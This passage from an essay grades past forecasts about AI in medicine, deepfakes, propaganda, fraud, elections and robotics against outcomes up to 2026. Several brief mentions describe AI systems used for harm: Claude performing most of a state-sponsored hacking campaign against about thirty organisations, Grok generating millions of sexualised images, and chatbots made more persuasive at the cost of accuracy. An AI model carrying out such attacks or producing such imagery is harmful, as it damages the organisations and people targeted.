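Besides reading scans, radiologists decide how a scan should be done, supervise it, teach, and discuss results with other doctors. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans. Langlotz gives a figure of 66.7%, but that includes time spent performing procedures. It is also an average of two studies, one of three Canadian hospitals and one of a single trainee. Neither figure represents radiologists who work from home and do almost nothing except read scans.

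The share matters less than the people arguing about it suggest, because hospitals would still need radiologists whichever figure is right. If AI halved the time radiologists spend reading images, it would save 18% of their hours on the first figure and 33% on the second, both of which are large savings.

So far, most of the tools haven't saved that much. American regulators have cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, but about 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Hospitals usually buy them one by one, and each can cost tens of thousands of dollars a year. In 2024 about 48% of radiologists used any AI. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the tools to a backseat driver who keeps pointing out hazards,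 and told Wachter, "If you want to help me drive, then you take over the driving".

Regulation and insurance make it hard to use the software without a doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a tool that assists doctors if it performs as well as those already on the market. Software that works without a doctor must also detect when a scan is too blurred or unusual for it to assess. The FDA is stricter here because one fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Insurers share this concern. Some malpractice policies cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

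IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, overcame these obstacles under several conditions. It may work alone only on sharp, well-centred photographs of adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it must refer everyone else to a specialist. The manufacturer also agreed to pay for harm caused by the system's errors when a clinic follows the instructions.

Some hospital managers think the rules now hold back software that is good enough. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes and disputes this, arguing that replacement would shift the risk of error to patients. The Swedish trial partly supports Katz, at least for screening mammograms.

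The last reason is that doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper or faster. A study in Vancouver found that radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. No radiologists lost their jobs. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and whole-body CT, once reserved for the worst accidents, became common.

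This explains digital imaging well, but it can't yet explain much about AI. If half of radiologists don't use AI and many of the rest find that it saves little time, AI can't have made scans much cheaper. Demand was already growing without it. The limits of the tools and the rules about who may sign a report better explain why there was no surplus of radiologists up to 2026, and growing demand explains why there was a shortage.

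Langlotz estimated in December 2025 that AI would cut the hours radiologists need for a given amount of work by 33% within five years, with a range from 14% to 49%. He expected the main savings to come from software that drafts reports and from leaving clearly normal X-rays and mammograms to AI. He concluded that growth in the number of scans would probably outweigh these savings, so job losses were unlikely.

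His own figures make that look less certain. If the number of scans doubles in ten years, it grows by a factor of √2 in five, or about 41%. Multiplying that by the hours still needed per scan gives the change in total work:

| Langlotz's estimate | Hours saved by AI | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14% | +22% |
| Middle | 33% | −5% |
| High | 49% | −28% |

The middle estimate gives a small fall. Plain X-rays have probably grown more slowly than CT and MRI, which would make the fall larger. But Langlotz thinks 33% is near the upper end of what will happen, because few hospitals will adopt everything, and the existing shortage would easily absorb a small fall. Radiologists' jobs therefore look secure for the next few years, but the evidence is little help in predicting the 2030s.

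Langlotz's 2017 slogan was partly right. Radiologists stayed and many adopted AI, as he expected. But those who use AI have not replaced those who don't, because hospitals have record vacancies and need both. One of his supporting examples, from 2019, was that cash machines hadn't reduced the number of American bank tellers. He cited an old projection that there would be 638,000 of them in 2018, but there were fewer than 500,000. The occupation had survived cash machines for decades, but it has kept shrinking as customers bank on their phones.

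### What Hinton says now

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That is a fair defence of his claim about what AI would be able to do, but his advice to stop training radiologists can't have been about image analysis alone.

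In a later talk, he said he had been off by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* Tripling his five-year timeline would move the date to 2031.

He went further in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), and called it "a bad prediction". His idea of a radiologist had come from a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of reading scans. He had also overlooked that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use more of it when it gets cheaper. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gave no date, which makes the new forecast much harder to prove wrong. When the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure.

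### Watson for Oncology

IBM's best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, failed because its advice wasn't good enough, a more basic problem than the one with the radiology forecasts. After its Watson computer system beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011, IBM worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to build the product. It read a patient's details and sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, called health care the company's "moonshot". In 2017 IBM said that by the end of the year the product would cover types of cancer that made up about 80% of the world's cases.

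Covering a cancer means only that the software produces a list for it. IBM sold the product to hospitals in several countries without any trials comparing how patients fared with and without the lists, which it would have needed to show that the lists helped. It did have studies of how often Watson agreed with local doctors. The software matched the doctors' choice in 93% of breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bengaluru and in about half of colon cancer cases at one in South Korea. Agreement with the doctors added little except reassurance, and the studies couldn't show who was right when Watson disagreed with them.

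The way IBM trained Watson made doctors at other hospitals likely to disagree with it. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering wrote up a modest number of invented patients and entered the treatments they would choose, so Watson's recommendations reflected the preferences of one rich American hospital rather than the results of thousands of treatments. Doctors elsewhere had different drugs, patients and insurance rules. Whenever treatment guidelines changed, someone had to retrain the system.

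In 2018 the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one hypothetical case, Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a patient who was already bleeding heavily. There is no evidence that the advice harmed a real patient, mostly because doctors could see it was wrong.

A separate Watson project at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, ended after the hospital had spent $62 million without using it to treat patients. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its health business. The forecast that Watson would transform cancer care was wrong about what the system could do. Watson looked more successful than it was because hospitals adopted it before anyone had tested its effect on patients.

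### An AI that asks questions

Obermeyer and Emanuel expected general diagnosis to be harder for AI than reading images. Doctors' notes were in free text that algorithms couldn't use, and each diagnosis seemed to need its own model. Language models removed both obstacles, since they can process free text and one model can cover any disease.

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Obermeyer and Emanuel were right that algorithms would suggest diagnoses and useful tests within about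 a decade, and the study appeared almost exactly ten years after their prediction.

All the cases were simulations. In an earlier version of the test, which Microsoft released in 2025, a program held the case file and revealed a finding only when the doctor or the AI asked for it. If the file didn't contain the result of a medical test they ordered, the program made up a plausible one. This is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, because it penalises anyone who doesn't ask for the relevant findings. But real patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely or are too ill to talk, and many never get a firm diagnosis.

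The size of the gap also depends on which doctors the AI is compared with. The journal picks its cases because they are puzzling, and a general physician faced with one would normally call a specialist. The doctors in the 2025 test had no reference materials and got 20% of the cases right. The emergency cases are closer to everyday work, and the AI's lead on them was 33 percentage points instead of 47.

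The results therefore don't show how patients would fare if doctors used the system, and a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford University gives a reason for caution. Language models alone identified the relevant condition in about 95% of written medical scenarios, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, partly because they didn't give the models important details. Doctors would surely do better than the public at this, but trials in clinics would have to show how much better.

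Obermeyer and Emanuel also predicted that such algorithms would reduce unnecessary testing. There is no good evidence of that yet, so their forecast about diagnosis is partly right.

### Accenture's $150 billion

In its 2017 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the consultancy Accenture made the largest financial claim, that AI applications "can potentially create $150 billion in annual savings" for American health care by 2026. The total was the sum of ten items, the largest of which were $40 billion from robot-assisted surgery in orthopaedics alone, $20 billion from virtual nursing assistants and $18 billion from help with paperwork.

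Automated reading of images came ninth, with an estimated saving of $3 billion. American radiologists earn roughly $20 billion a year in total, so even if the whole saving came out of their pay, it would cut that pay by only about 15%. The consultancy had good reason to estimate high, yet it expected far less from AI in radiology than Hinton did.

Accenture explained its method in a single paragraph, which mentions experts' views, market trends and clinical studies but gives no calculation. A chart in the same report shows AI meeting 20% of the unmet demand for clinicians, but is labeled "not to scale and is illustrative". The figure for robotic surgery is especially puzzling, because surgeons control or closely direct the robots, and it is unclear how much of any saving comes from AI.

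We could try to test the forecast against total spending. Federal actuaries expect American health spending of $6.0 trillion in 2026, or 18.7% of the economy, according to CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*. In 2018 they had projected about $5.7 trillion and 19.7% for the same year. The newer projection is about $300 billion higher in dollars but one percentage point lower as a share of the economy. That percentage point is worth about $320 billion, twice the saving Accenture predicted. Inflation explains most of the contradiction, since it raised both health spending and the size of the economy.

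Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, and $150 billion is 2.5% of total health spending, so new drugs or an ageing population could hide a saving of that size. Accenture's forecast is also too vague to score. Savings on particular tasks may not lower total spending if people use more care, an effect that Hinton overlooked. Spending grew faster in 2025 than the actuaries had expected because Americans used more health care, MedTech Dive reports.

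## Warnings about fake media and propaganda, against the record

Most forecasts about AI and public information were warnings, unlike the medical forecasts, which were mostly promises. Respondents to the 2018 Pew canvassing feared "mayhem" from propaganda and cybercrime, and other writers had already described both in detail. Many of the warnings were about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake AI-generated images, videos or voice recordings of a person. The name comes from a Reddit user who in late 2017 began posting sex videos with celebrities' faces swapped in.

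### What the authors feared

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues (2018), considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its scenarios included forged videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks, messages tailored to individual voters in swing districts, and floods of automated posts that would bury real information. The authors presented these as illustrations, not definitive forecasts, but stated elsewhere in the report that they expected AI to make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

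The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) were more definite. They wrote in *Deep Fakes* that the ability to make such fakes was "sure to diffuse rapidly" and that well-timed ones were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" in an election. They also described a "liar's dividend", in which a guilty person can dismiss a real video because people know that anyone can fake one.

These warnings contain four claims: that fakes would become cheap and convincing, that people would make a lot of them, that fakes would change elections, and that they would reduce trust in real evidence. The first is about capability, the second about adoption, and the other two about effects. Hardly any of the warnings included dates.

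### Forecasts with a deadline

A few forecasters made specific predictions. In 2018 Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard and MIT programme on AI ethics, arranged a bet among researchers about whether a political deepfake would go viral that year. In *How Deepfakes Could Disrupt the 2020 US Election* (Defense One, summer 2019), John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution predicted that deepfakes would be "a feature" of the election. Gartner (2017) made several forecasts about false information in the same press release as its forecast about jobs. *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* (Anderson and Rainie, 2017) asked experts whether the "information environment" would improve within ten years.

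| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" side of the bet: a deepfake of a candidate passes two million views before anyone debunks it | 2018 | None did | Wrong |
| Villasenor: deepfakes feature in the American election | 2020 | A few appeared, none important | Too vague to score |
| Hwang: no significant appearance in that election | 2020 | As forecast | Right |
| Gartner: AI makes fakes faster than AI can detect them | 2020 | Detectors did poorly on unfamiliar videos | Right |
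| Gartner: a major country legislates against false information | 2020 | France did in 2018 | Right |
| Gartner: most people in rich countries consume more false information than true | 2022 | Far from it | Wrong |
| Anderson and Rainie: 51% expect no improvement | 2027 | Little sign of improvement | Not yet due |

The bet specified an event, a date and a threshold, and the stakes were cocktails. The condition about debunking mattered because, under a looser rule, the two sides could have disputed whether a fake video of Barack Obama counted. That video had more than 4.8 million views by September, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). But Obama wasn't a candidate, and the comedian Jordan Peele had made the video as a warning and appeared in it himself, so it deceived nobody for long.

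In May 2019, a deceptive political video made without AI reached an audience that large. Someone had slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that her speech sounded slurred. People viewed it more than three million times, according to Valley News.

Hwang had expected this. He argued in Undark (2018) that propagandists want to spread as much as possible for as little money as possible, and that a crude edit or a false caption was much cheaper than machine learning. That was a good reason to expect deepfakes to have little effect in 2020. He also thought that they "may never pose a significant threat", partly because detection was improving too and because AI couldn't write a believable story to go with the pictures, but neither of those reasons still holds.

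Facebook ran a contest to detect altered videos, with $1 million in prizes. It hired more than 3,000 actors and released 115,000 ten-second videos, most of them altered, for competitors to train their programs on (Fortune, 2020). The best accuracy was about 83% on the public test and only 65% on a second test with unfamiliar videos. Gartner was therefore right that fakes would outpace detection, but its forecast deserves little credit because Gartner said in its press release that detection already lagged in 2017.

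Gartner's forecast for 2022 was much bolder. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that news made up about 14% of Americans' media consumption and fake-news sites about 0.15%, which is roughly 1% of the news. Their method missed falsehoods from friends, politicians and ordinary news outlets, but false information would have had to be about fifty times more common than they found for the forecast to come true. Americans might still have believed the forecast, since respondents to a 2020 Knight Foundation survey guessed on average that 65% of the news they saw on social media was misinformation.

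Pew Research Center's *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* (2017) reports a canvassing for Pew and Elon University in which 51% of 1,116 respondents expected no improvement and 49% expected one. The organisers had invited more than 8,000 people. The answer options favoured the pessimists. The question contrasted improvement with deterioration, but the two possible answers were "improved" and "not improved", so anyone who expected no change had to choose the same answer as those who expected deterioration.

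Some optimists hoped that crowds would check facts. X and Facebook now attach notes written by users to misleading posts, although Meta, Facebook's owner, introduced its version in 2025 to replace professional fact-checkers in the United States. Tom Rosenstiel of the American Press Institute predicted that deceivers would adapt to any fix, and his comparison of misinformation to crime, which a society manages but never eliminates, still fits. In a more recent Pew survey, summarised in beSpacific's *Many Americans say they often come across inaccurate news*, 51% of Americans said they found it difficult to tell what was true in the news.

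### How fakes became cheap and convincing

In 2018 a New York Times reporter needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to put his own face on Pratt's body, and the result was only semi-realistic, according to *Deep Fakes*. In January 2023, about five years after Brundage and colleagues published their report, Microsoft researchers presented a program that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. By then image generators and ChatGPT were also available to the public. Video took longer, but by late 2025 anyone with OpenAI's Sora app could type a sentence and get a realistic clip with sound.

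The forecast that fakes would become cheap to make and convincing was right. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies and found that participants identified deepfakes correctly about 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

OpenAI had acted on a similar forecast about text. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage for several paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. Releasing larger versions in stages would leave time to study the risks, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI released the full model in November. By then several outsiders had reproduced the work in whole or in part, and one had announced he would publish his own copy, according to CSET, a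 research centre at Georgetown University.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". GPT-2's writing became incoherent too easily to be of much use to a propagandist, so the nine-month delay probably prevented very little harm. OpenAI's expectations about later models were more accurate. It expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more coherently, and in October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks in under two years that used its models for scams, propaganda, hacking and similar purposes. It also expected detection to become harder. Its detector had recognised GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, but a more general one released in 2023 caught only 26% of AI-written passages, and OpenAI withdrew it within six months.

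### Who makes deepfakes, and of whom

In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Nearly all other public discussion was about politics. *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem*, a column in The Verge, criticised most coverage for treating pornography as "an embarrassing sideshow". Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, published a reply to the sceptics arguing that deepfakes were already seriously damaging women's lives. Chesney and Citron had predicted in 2018 that most victims of fake sex videos would be female.

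They had also quoted a man who made a video of a former schoolmate from about 380 photos on her social media accounts. Today's tools need only one photo. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or some 190 a minute. The estimate is based on a sample of 20,000 images and includes people in underwear or swimwear, so not all of the three million are fake nudes. But even a small fraction of that number would exceed everything Deeptrace found online in 2019.

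Children are among the victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. About one in 17 young Americans surveyed by the child-safety organisation Thorn said that someone had made a fake nude of them.

The forecast that people would make deepfakes in large numbers was therefore right, and the forecasts that put sexual abuse first were the most accurate about what those deepfakes would show. It is less clear whether AI has increased the amount of political falsehood. The researcher Renée DiResta told the journalist Mathew Ingram that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce and so brings in more people, but other experts doubted that the total supply had grown, since lies were already cheap to produce.

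### Fraud and hacking

Brundage and colleagues predicted that criminals would imitate voices and "perhaps eventually" appear as someone else in a video chat. The first well-known case of voice fraud came in 2019, when a British energy company paid €220,000 to a caller who sounded like the head of its German parent. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake.

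The forecast about impersonation was right, although older kinds of fraud still account for most of the money lost to online crime. The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million, or about 4% of the almost $21 billion that Americans reported losing to online crime that year. The true share is probably higher, since victims who don't realize a voice was synthetic won't mention AI.

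A cybercriminal could send the same crude email to a million people and fool very few, or research one target and write a message that would probably work. The warning was that software could do the research and writing, so criminals would no longer have to choose. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this with 101 volunteers. Personalised emails from a fully automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click on a link, the same as emails by human experts. Generic emails got 12%.

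Automated hacking took longer to arrive than many expected. In early 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no documented AI-based attack, but they cited a survey at a leading security conference in which 62% of respondents expected one within a year. The first large case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work.

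The 2018 report also predicted that AI would speed up the discovery of software flaws. By mid-November 2026, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. Defenders found many of the new flaws, and nobody knows how many of the attacks used AI. The cyberattack forecast was partly right, because it got the direction correct but expected "soon" a change that took seven years or more.

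### Did deepfakes change elections?

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, the first big election year after convincing fakes became cheap to make. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined all 78 cases of AI use in a tracker kept by the magazine WIRED. In half of the cases, nobody meant to deceive. For example, candidates used AI to translate their speeches, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid arrest. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American charity, that found crude edits and false captions to be seven times as common as AI fakes.

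Britain's Alan Turing Institute reached similar conclusions in a series of reviews. It looked at 112 national elections since the start of 2023 and found signs of AI interference in 19. It then identified 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Its review of the American election found no evidence that AI had changed the result, but found that fakes had spread widely and fuelled arguments. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections.

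These counts include only what somebody noticed. WIRED's tracker relied on news reports, and Meta's fact-checkers could label only the posts they looked at and recognised as AI. The counts also miss most of what people forwarded in private messages, which matter a great deal in countries such as India. Still, a fake that nobody reported probably did not reach a large part of the electorate.

Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 came close to the scenario that worried Chesney and Citron most, a damaging video released just before the vote. A few days before polling day, a fake news broadcast showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Her campaign denounced it immediately, and she won with 63% of the vote. She was so far ahead that the video would have had to fool a huge number of voters to change the result.

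In the American midterm campaigns of 2026, some of the fakes came from the parties themselves. In March, the Republican Senate campaign committee released an AI video of a Democratic candidate in Texas reading his real tweets aloud and adding comments he had never made, according to Robo Rhythms' *AI Deepfakes Are Official Campaign Strategy. The 2026 Midterms Proved It*. The technology site counted at least five such incidents, but the count is not a systematic survey and doesn't show whether any votes changed. Forecasters in 2018 had mostly imagined foreign agents and anonymous forgers, who would have to hide, whereas an official committee can publish a fake under its own name and defend it as satire or commentary.

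### Why nobody can count changed votes

Platforms can count how often people watch a video, but not how many people change their vote because of it. Suppose five million people vote, a fake reaches one million of them, and one in fifty of those switches from candidate A to candidate B. That moves 20,000 votes and changes the margin by 40,000, or 0.8 percentage points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so no pollster would notice this change, even though it would be enough to decide a close race.

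High view counts can also overstate how many people a video deceived. AI-made videos mocking the idea of Americans returning to factory work spread widely in 2025, and one got 19 million views on X, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. That is more than nine times the threshold in Hwang's bet, but viewers could see that the videos were jokes.

A deepfake may have lost the liberal leader Michal Šimečka votes in Slovakia's 2023 election without changing the result, though people cite this election more often than any other as one that a deepfake decided. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which he seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost by five points after some polls had put it ahead, but the polls had been close, other parties had been campaigning hard against him, and a five-point gap is far larger than the effect in the example above.

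The claim that a fake is "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" is too vague to score, because it has no deadline and we might not recognise the outcome if it happened. The more specific fear that deepfakes would disrupt the 2020 or 2024 American elections was wrong. Brookings made a forecast that has held up better. It accepted that one spectacular fake could swing an election, but thought it more likely that amateurs would upload large numbers of fakes and gradually erode people's trust in digital content.

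### Persuasion by chatbot

Experiments can measure persuasion directly because researchers randomly assign what each person sees. The strongest recent results concern conversation rather than fake video. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the typical effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about ten points.

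Brundage and colleagues expected AI to persuade by sending "precisely the right message at precisely the right time" to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalising the arguments made little difference. Models became more persuasive when they were trained to persuade and when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The evidence on personalisation conflicts, since the earlier debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues found that personal details made GPT-4 considerably more persuasive, but Hackenburg's experiment had about 85 times as many participants.

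The forecast that AI would be able to change political opinions was right, though personal targeting seems to matter less than predicted. These participants were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics for several minutes. A campaign would first have to get undecided voters to do the same for free, and most of them avoid political conversation. A large effect is more plausible if a company or government makes a chatbot that people already consult about other things favour one party. No forecaster in the 2018 sources clearly described that possibility, because no such chatbots existed.

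### Real evidence that people call fake

Henry Ajder, who co-wrote the Deeptrace report, told MIT Technology Review that the "more tangible threat" was people using the idea of deepfakes to dismiss real recordings. This had already happened in Gabon, where the government released a video at the end of 2018 of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill and out of sight for months. Bongo looked so stiff that opponents suspected a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation in the video.

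Politicians elsewhere have since used the same excuse. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that a genuine photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was made by AI. The evidence that such claims work is mixed. In experiments reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when the report was in writing, but generally not when there was a video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so denying a real video may work better now.

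The prediction that fake media would erode trust was partly right. Liars do dismiss real evidence as fake, and many people say they struggle to tell what is true, but they said so before deepfakes too. Trust in news had already been falling for decades in the United States, so further decline was to be expected even without deepfakes.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Hwang argued in 2018 that news coverage of deepfakes was itself a defence because it put the public on guard. If so, the quiet elections of 2020 and 2024 could be evidence that the warnings worked. Reddit and other sites also cracked down on deepfakes within months of their appearance, and Brundage and colleagues thought this had at least slowed their spread. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the 2024 election.

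Those refusals are the defence most likely to have mattered, but some users presumably wanted only a joke, and anyone determined to deceive could use another program. No safeguard applied to crude fakes, which remained available throughout. If propagandists could get most of what they wanted with a false caption, blocking deepfakes prevented only the small harm that AI would have added. Governments did less than companies. American federal agencies put off rules on AI in campaigns until it was too late to affect the 2024 election, as the security expert Bruce Schneier complained before the vote.

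In survey experiments, warnings about deepfakes made American voters more likely to disbelieve real political videos and no better at recognising fake ones. Such warnings could therefore increase the liar's dividend.

The warnings did not prevent the harm from sexual deepfakes, which grew enormously after 2018. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Regulators began enforcing that rule in May 2026, with penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Resemble AI (2026), a company that sells deepfake detection. Enforcement began almost eight years after Chesney and Citron described the problem, and victims still have to find the images before they can request their removal.

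## Dated predictions scored every year by their author

Hardly anyone who warned about deepfakes gave a date, and few forecasters of any kind go back to score their own predictions. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who was too pessimistic about driverless taxis, has done both. He directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded several robot companies, including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), he observed that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstrations. He then predicted dates for 43 developments in cars, in robotics and AI, and in human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050.

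### How Brooks dates and marks his predictions

He published the predictions on 1 January 2018 with three kinds of label. "No earlier than 2028" means the event won't happen before 2028. "By 2028" means it will have happened by the end of that year. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. A few predictions have both a "no earlier than" date and a "by" date.

Each January Brooks reprints his prediction tables and colour-codes the dates that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic (the event came sooner than he said) or too optimistic (it came later, or still hasn't come). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he refused to make allowances for forecasts upset by the pandemic, arguing that forecasters should expect unexpected delays.

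Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), eight years after making his predictions, that they had "held up pretty well" but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he closed every remaining prediction dated before 2030, some of them nearly a year and a half early. That left 19 predictions open.

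### Where an outside grader would disagree

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Outside grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Held, though too optimistic | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Held (called early) | Not yet due |
| A driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up points in a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Looks as if it has happened, but isn't what companies promised | Wrong |
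| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right | Partly right |
| Popular press starts to say the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Right | Too vague to score |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic | Right |

The predictions about the number of cities are fairly easy to score. Waymo was in three cities at the end of 2024 and in 14 by September 2026. To prove the 50-city forecast wrong, driverless services would have to reach 36 more by the end of 2027. That is very unlikely, but a strict grader would still wait until then to score the forecast.

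The forecast for 2032 is the clearest case of a technology arriving long before Brooks said it could. Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had described. He added a category called "hemming and hawing", for technologies that seem to have arrived but differ from what everyone expected, instead of marking the forecast as too pessimistic.

Brooks's defence is that companies had promised cars that would drive themselves, and Waymo's cars need three groups of people to keep them going. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff help stuck cars, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Paying these helpers uses up part of the saving from not paying a driver, which was the commercial attraction of a driverless taxi. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to stop and often won't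 take him to his own house.

That is a good criticism of the companies, but the grade depends on what Brooks himself predicted. In *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), well before Waymo opened in San Francisco, he wrote that a truly driverless service would have no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's remote staff advise the cars but don't drive them, as Brooks acknowledges. By *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), his definition also ruled out anyone "in the loop at a company office", which is a much harder test.

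The complaint about stopping places has more support in the original wording, because the word "arbitrary" does appear in the 2032 forecast. But the same table also lists a more limited taxi service, in which passengers get on and off at marked points "like bus stops". Waymo's cars stop at ordinary kerbs, often half a block from where the passenger wanted, so they are closer to the service in the 2032 forecast.

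Brooks has also applied two different rules on whether remotely assisted cars count. When he closed the 50-city forecast in July 2026, he counted them because the forecast would hold either way. If they count for the 2032 forecast too, it fails. A San Francisco taxi driver who trusted the 2032 forecast in 2018 would have expected at least fourteen years without competition from such cars, but got about six.

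The date of another taxi forecast has changed. The 2019 and 2021 scorecards list the first driverless taxi service, with marked stops and limited hours, as due no earlier than 2022. Scorecards from 2022 on list 2021 instead. This is probably a copying mistake, because Brooks waited until January 2022 to mark the forecast as correct, which fits the original date. Still, the new date is easier to satisfy. Waymo opened its service near Phoenix in October 2020, so if that service counts, the change reduces his error from about fifteen months to three.

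Brooks gives language models as his example of the "next big thing". He had predicted that it would be something people were already working on, with papers already published, and the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind these models, came out in 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was "lucky on that date". But his prediction also said "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning on a very large scale. In January 2022 Brooks listed transformers among the candidates but objected that all of them derived from deep learning. He wrote that if the field produced nothing else, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade", but two years later he marked the prediction as correct.

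He was right that AI would get a widely accepted new focus in those five years. That was a fairly safe prediction, because by his own account the field has always had a next big thing. The new focus also wasn't the break with deep learning that he had forecast.

Brooks based his score for the press forecast mainly on an Economist article headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". An article about the technology's limits doesn't go as far as declaring its era over, and he conceded that most coverage was still hype. But he had forecast only that stories declaring the era over would start to appear, and a year earlier he had noticed opinion pieces that did so. Whether he was right depends on whether a few opinion pieces are enough. Anyone who took his forecast about journalists as a hint about the technology would have been badly misled, since ChatGPT was two years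 away.

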